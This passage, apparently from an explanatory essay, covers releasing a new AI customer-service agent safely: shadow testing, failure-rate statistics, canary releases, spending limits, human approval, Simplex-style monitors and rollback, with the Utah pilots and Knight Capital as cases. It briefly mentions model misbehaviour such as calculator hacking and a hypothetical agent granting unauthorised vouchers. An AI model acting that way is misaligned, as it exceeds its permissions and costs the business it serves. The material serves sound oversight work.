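RAC would start with the most recent action for which it has a compensation. It would find no tool that takes back an email, so it would skip that action. For the refund, it might query a language model, which could suggest charging the customer's card. The customer would then have a written confirmation of 800 euros and a new charge that she never agreed to. An employee should make this decision and write to her before taking any money.

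The deletion is the easiest to prepare for, because the shop can move deleted records to a backup, as STRATUS does. The nearest equivalent for an email is to delay it for a few minutes, which again requires a queue. Frequent comparisons help with compensation even when they come after commit, because the customer is more likely to return the money if the shop contacts her within minutes than if it contacts her a week later.

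### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Before the shop compensates for a refund, it has to know that the refund went through. The provider may pay the customer and then lose the connection before its confirmation arrives. If the shop assumes the refund failed and tries again, it may pay twice. The customer may also never have received the money, in which case the shop would be wrong to assume success and ask for it back. The same problem arises when a queue releases an action.

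*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation. Its main study used two small open models on twelve tasks, including payments, messages and database changes. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a service carried out an action but its confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

Repeating the call duplicated its effect in 53.3% of runs. Idempotency keys reduced this to 45.4%. They prevented every duplicate at the three services that supported them, but six of the twelve services had no protection against repeated requests. The retry rule probably mattered more here than the model's judgement, because the software repeated the call after any error. The shop should therefore look up the refund in the provider's records before it repeats or compensates for anything.

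Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a non-exhaustive survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, found only 27 that offered any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include systems that only restore the agent's own memory or reverse an unfinished workflow. Even fewer deal with completed outside effects, such as payments.

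Ding and colleagues also warn that restoring an agent to an earlier point can itself cause damage. The agent may repeat a refund request in slightly different words, so the provider treats it as new and pays again. The shop should record every refund it releases, along with the provider's reply. If the agent returns to a point before the refund, the software can give it the recorded reply instead of sending another request.

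## Deciding when to put the candidate in charge

Since the shop can't undo many of an agent's actions, it needs good evidence before it lets the candidate perform them. The fifth premise is that a long run without unexpected differences provides this evidence, so the shop has to decide how long the run must be.

### Estimating the rate of differences

Groš and colleagues sketch a way to make this decision for ordinary patches. The operator runs both versions until a difference appears, repairs the fault and starts the comparison again. After N differences, the operator uses the N waiting times to estimate the chance that no difference will appear in the next t days. The researchers suggest setting t to the time until the next patch.

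The method assumes that differences occur at a constant average rate of λ per day. If we divide the t days into n very short intervals, the chance of a difference in any one interval is about λt/n, so the chance of no differences in t days is about (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt).

The obvious estimate of λ is N divided by the total waiting time. On average it is too high by a factor of N/(N − 1), so Groš and colleagues use a corrected version:

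λ = (N − 1) / ΣTᵢ

Suppose the shop finds four differences, after waits of 2, 5, 11 and 22 days. The waits add up to 40 days, so the estimated rate is 3/40, or 0.075 a day. The chance of going 30 days without another difference is e^(−0.075 × 30), about 10.5%, so the shop should keep testing. The estimate is very rough, though. Its standard error, λ/√(N − 2), is 0.053 a day, and with a rate one standard error lower or higher, the chance would be 52% or 2%.

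A constant rate is a poor assumption because the operator repairs each fault. The waits in the example roughly double each time, which suggests the repairs are working, but the formula uses only their sum. If the waits had come in the opposite order, the answer would still be 10.5%, even though the candidate would seem to be getting worse. The formula also ignores the time since the last repair. If the candidate has run for 30 days without a difference, those days don't count until a fifth difference ends the wait.

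The formula is unreliable when there are few past differences. After one difference, it gives a rate of zero and a 100% chance of a clean month. With no differences, there are no waiting times to use. It also gives every difference the same weight, so an odd greeting counts as much as an 800-euro refund to the wrong order.

A programmer can often fix a bug without affecting the rest of a program, but a new line in an agent's instructions may change its behaviour in any case it handles. The clean days before the change are evidence about the old version, so the shop should start counting again.

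### How much a clean run rules out

If a candidate has handled n cases without a failure, statisticians' rule of three gives the shop 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the candidate fails in a share p of cases, independently of one another, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The rule counts cases instead of days, which suits a shop that is much busier in December than in February.

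| Clean cases | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in 3,000 cases raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Whether ten failures in 10,000 cases are acceptable depends on what they are, since ten clumsy emails matter much less than ten refunds that are each 720 euros too high.

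The limit also holds only if the comparison catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit after 3,000 clean cases is a failure rate of 0.2%. Similar cases also provide less evidence. If a carrier loses a whole lorry of parcels, the shop may get hundreds of cases that week, but they test nearly the same thing.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* makes assumptions of this kind explicit. After the release of GPT-5.4, the OpenAI researchers searched about 700,000 samples of its traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that the search would find any new kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of samples, or about 1 in 35,000. The calculation has four ingredients:

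- The search always finds a new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
- There are at most 10 new kinds.
- The samples are independent of one another.
- The overall chance of missing a kind at or above the threshold is at most 5%.

A kind of misbehaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than 10 times. For the same sample, the rule of three would give a much lower limit of 0.0004%, but only for one kind of failure, and only if the search can detect that kind from a single example.

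The researchers found no new kind of misbehavior. That is reassuring if their search is as sensitive as they assumed, but the only evidence of its sensitivity comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common. They were also checking a model that was already in use. A shop with 10,000 cases a month would need almost six years to collect a shadow sample as large as theirs.

Even OpenAI can't rely on sampling to catch very rare failures, because a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. The shop could do this with expensive orders or disputed deliveries, if it knows which cases are dangerous.

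### Situations that more shadow time can't reach

The candidate described earlier mistypes the order number in 1% of cases and responds to the provider's refusal with a 300-euro voucher. If the shop resets the candidate to the incumbent's history after every step and treats the typing mistake as harmless, the shop could log three million cases without one costly failure, because the incumbent's histories contain no refusals for the candidate to respond to.

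Let q be the share of cases in which the candidate would leave the incumbent's path if it were in charge. In the other cases, the log shows everything the candidate would do, so after n clean cases, failures there add at most about 3/n to its overall failure rate. The log puts no limit on how often the candidate fails after leaving the path, so the limit on its overall failure rate is about q + 3/n. A longer run gives a more accurate estimate of q but doesn't reduce it. In the voucher example, the limit is 1.1% after 3,000 cases and 1.0001% after three million.

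Private copies and simulators can explore some of the missing situations, but customers also adapt to the version in charge. If the candidate readily accepts claims about lost parcels, dishonest customers will eventually find out and make more false ones. Customers had no reason to do this with the incumbent, so no amount of its traffic would reveal the problem.

### Letting the candidate act on a few cases

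To observe these situations, the shop has to let the candidate act for real while limiting the damage it can do. A canary release does this by giving the candidate a small share of the cases, in which it receives real confirmation numbers, refusals and customer replies.

The expected harm depends on how quickly the shop notices a fault. Suppose it handles r cases a day and gives a share s of them to the candidate. Each of the candidate's cases has a chance p of failing, and a failure costs L euros. The shop stops the candidate D days after the first failure. The expected loss is then:

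L × (1 + r × s × p × D)

The 1 stands for the first failure, and the second term for the failures that follow before the shop reacts. Take 400 cases a day, the voucher habit (p = 1%, L = 300 euros) and a shop that takes a week to notice:

| | Candidate handles 1% of cases | Candidate handles all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's cases per day | 4 | 400 |
| Average wait for the first failure | 25 days | 6 hours |
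| Expected failures before the shop stops it | 1.28 | 29 |
| Expected loss | 384 euros | 8,700 euros |

The canary release saves money only on failures after the first. With or without it, the candidate handles about 100 cases before it issues the first voucher, and if the shop noticed that voucher immediately, it would lose 300 euros in both columns. The test is also slow because the candidate handles only a small share of the cases. A week-long canary release covers only 28 cases and would miss the voucher problem about three times out of four.

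Nubank and Fin both start new versions at 1% of traffic. The OpenAI researchers treat use by the company's own employees as a deployment that needs its own risk forecast. Employees are a convenient first group because the company can reach them easily if something goes wrong, but they may not use an agent the way customers do.

### Spending limits and human approval

The shop can also reduce the loss from each failure. If the software rejects any voucher above 50 euros, a voucher failure costs at most 50 euros instead of 300. The shop also needs a daily budget, because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. A budget of 500 euros caps the day's total even if the shop has badly underestimated how often the candidate fails. The software that runs the tools has to enforce the budget, because a faulty candidate may ignore an instruction to stay within it.

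Limits on permissions work similarly. The candidate might start with lookups and small refunds, and get access to vouchers later. But good results with small refunds are weak evidence about large ones, so each increase starts a new test. Emails need separate rules because it is hard to put a dollar amount on a careless promise.

If an employee approves each refund before it goes out, the candidate can work on the whole range of cases from the start. An approved refund returns a real confirmation number, so the candidate doesn't need the substitute results that shadow mode depends on. Only when the employee rejects a request does the candidate face a situation it wouldn't meet if it were in charge.

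An employee who catches a share c of the failures reduces the expected harm by the same share. At five minutes each, 100 approvals take a little over eight hours. The shop shouldn't assume that c stays high, since someone who has approved 99 correct refunds may not read the hundredth carefully. It could insert a few deliberately wrong requests, which the software would never carry out, and count how many the employee catches.

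### Utah's schedule for prescriptions

A pilot in Utah combines approval, narrow permissions and gradual release. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
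3. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The system can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. These restrictions limit the likely harm from a bad prescription, and the daily review helps people notice faults sooner. The first stage alone is weak evidence, because even if the doctors found no mistakes in it, the rule of three would allow a failure rate as high as 3%, or 15 bad prescriptions among the next 500 patients.

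Utah has similar schedules for systems that renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has doctors approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are issued, and then check 5–10% of renewals every month. The agreement's benchmarks include how often the doctors agree with the system, but they don't set a pass mark.

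The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets agreement thresholds for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medication. Doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Setting the thresholds in advance prevents the company from deciding afterwards that a poor result was good enough. But 250 requests is a small sample. The first threshold allows four disagreements, and a system that doctors would disagree with on 3% of all requests would meet it about 13% of the time.

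Later stages find faults more slowly. If doctors check 5% of renewals, about 20 faulty ones go out for each one they see, and checking monthly adds to the delay. That may be acceptable for a rare and minor fault, but an update could introduce a new fault when checks are weakest. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety parameters, but it bases the schedule on the number of patients. A shop using this schedule should return to an earlier stage after any update that could change the agent's decisions.

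Counting cases instead of days means that a slow start delays the handover without weakening the test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most.

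### A trusted version that can take over

Under these schedules, the candidate can still go seriously wrong in any case it handles. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which limits the situations a new version can get into. It lets engineers update the software that controls a machine while the machine is running. The new controller, which may perform better but which nobody fully trusts yet, is installed alongside a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

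A typical example is a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole:

1. Engineers calculate the positions and speeds from which the trusted controller can still bring the pole upright. These make up the recovery region.
2. The new controller moves the cart as long as the pole and cart stay well inside this region.
3. If they get close to its edge, the monitor switches to the trusted controller, which steadies the pole.
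4. The engineers can then repair the new controller or let it try again.

The new controller can act differently from the old one at every moment, and it has to differ to perform better. Its own actions create the situations in which it is tested.

For the refund agent, the shop could call a case recoverable if the incumbent or an employee can still resolve it acceptably for less than 100 euros. The candidate could then refund the headphones by itself, because the shop would lose at most 80 euros. The monitor would hand the case over before the candidate issued an 800-euro refund or a 300-euro voucher.

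This is much less secure than the original. A pole tips gradually, so the monitor can intervene before the pole is past recovery, but a single email can make a recoverable case unrecoverable. The monitor therefore has to check each action before it takes effect. Engineers can also measure the cart and predict its motion from physics. The shop has no equations to predict how its customers will behave, and it may not even know the current state of a case, for example if an employee refunded the order that morning without updating the record.

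The incumbent is another language model rather than a simple, verified controller, and the shop knows its faults only from experience. A safer fallback would be a short program that stops all payments on the case and passes it to an employee.

### Changing versions in the middle of a case

When the incumbent takes over a case, it has to continue from a history that the candidate produced. The same problem arises in the other direction if the shop promotes the candidate while cases are open. In *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, van Dongen and Guardiani (2026) show what can go wrong with an agent that checks payments for fraud:

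1. A tool gives a payment a risk score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which means that it is highly suspicious.
2. Before the model receives the score, the developer replaces the agent with a new version, whose scale runs from 0 to 100.
3. The new version resumes with the old score and the new description of the tool. The model takes 8 out of 100 to be a low risk and lets the payment through.

After a policy changes, the new version can make a mistaken decision that looks reasonable and causes no crash. For example, an employee may have approved a refund under the old rules, and the new version may treat this as approval under the new ones.

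Van Dongen and Guardiani recommend finishing every task on the version that started it and sending only new tasks to the latest version. They work on software that does this, but the advice is sound even without that software. At the shop, the promoted candidate would take new cases while the incumbent finished the open ones. Some customers take weeks to reply, so the shop has to promote the candidate well before the AI company shuts off the incumbent's model.

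This rule conflicts with Simplex, which depends on switching in the middle of a task. It also leaves a version in charge of its open cases after the shop discovers a dangerous fault in it. When that happens, Van Dongen and Guardiani let the operator, as an exception, move a task to another version or cancel and restart it. Before moving a case, the shop would have to translate its history, for instance by turning 8 out of 10 into 80 out of 100. Restarting avoids the translation, but the new run may refund the customer again unless it has a record of the first refund. If only a few cases are open, giving them to an employee is probably safest.

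### Knight Capital and the limits of rollback

If promotion goes badly, the shop can go back to the old version, but a rollback restores only the software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, describes a rollback that made the damage worse. Knight was a large American stockbroker whose software automatically sent customers' orders to the exchanges:

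1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.
2. The new code used a marker on incoming orders that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers.
3. On 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.
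4. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The marked orders then activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had installed the code in stages, but this did little to test it because the trading programme it was written for didn't begin until 1 August. The rollback failed because the old software was now receiving orders marked for the new software. A rollback in the shop could fail in a similar way. Suppose the candidate introduces an order status, "partly refunded", and the shop then goes back to the incumbent. If the incumbent doesn't recognise the status, it may refund the full price. Before relying on the incumbent as a fallback, the shop should test it on records and conversations that the candidate has produced. Mvedsua also keeps the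 old version running as a fallback after the swap, but only until a client uses a feature the old version lacks.

Even a perfect rollback would have left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 154 stocks. The shop's customers would also keep their vouchers after a rollback, and its staff would have to compensate for each mistake separately.

A quick stop would have helped Knight far more. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the trading when Knight passed it. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The shop's software should therefore block further payments automatically once the daily budget is reached, and staff need a way to switch off the refund tool for both versions before they look for the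 cause.
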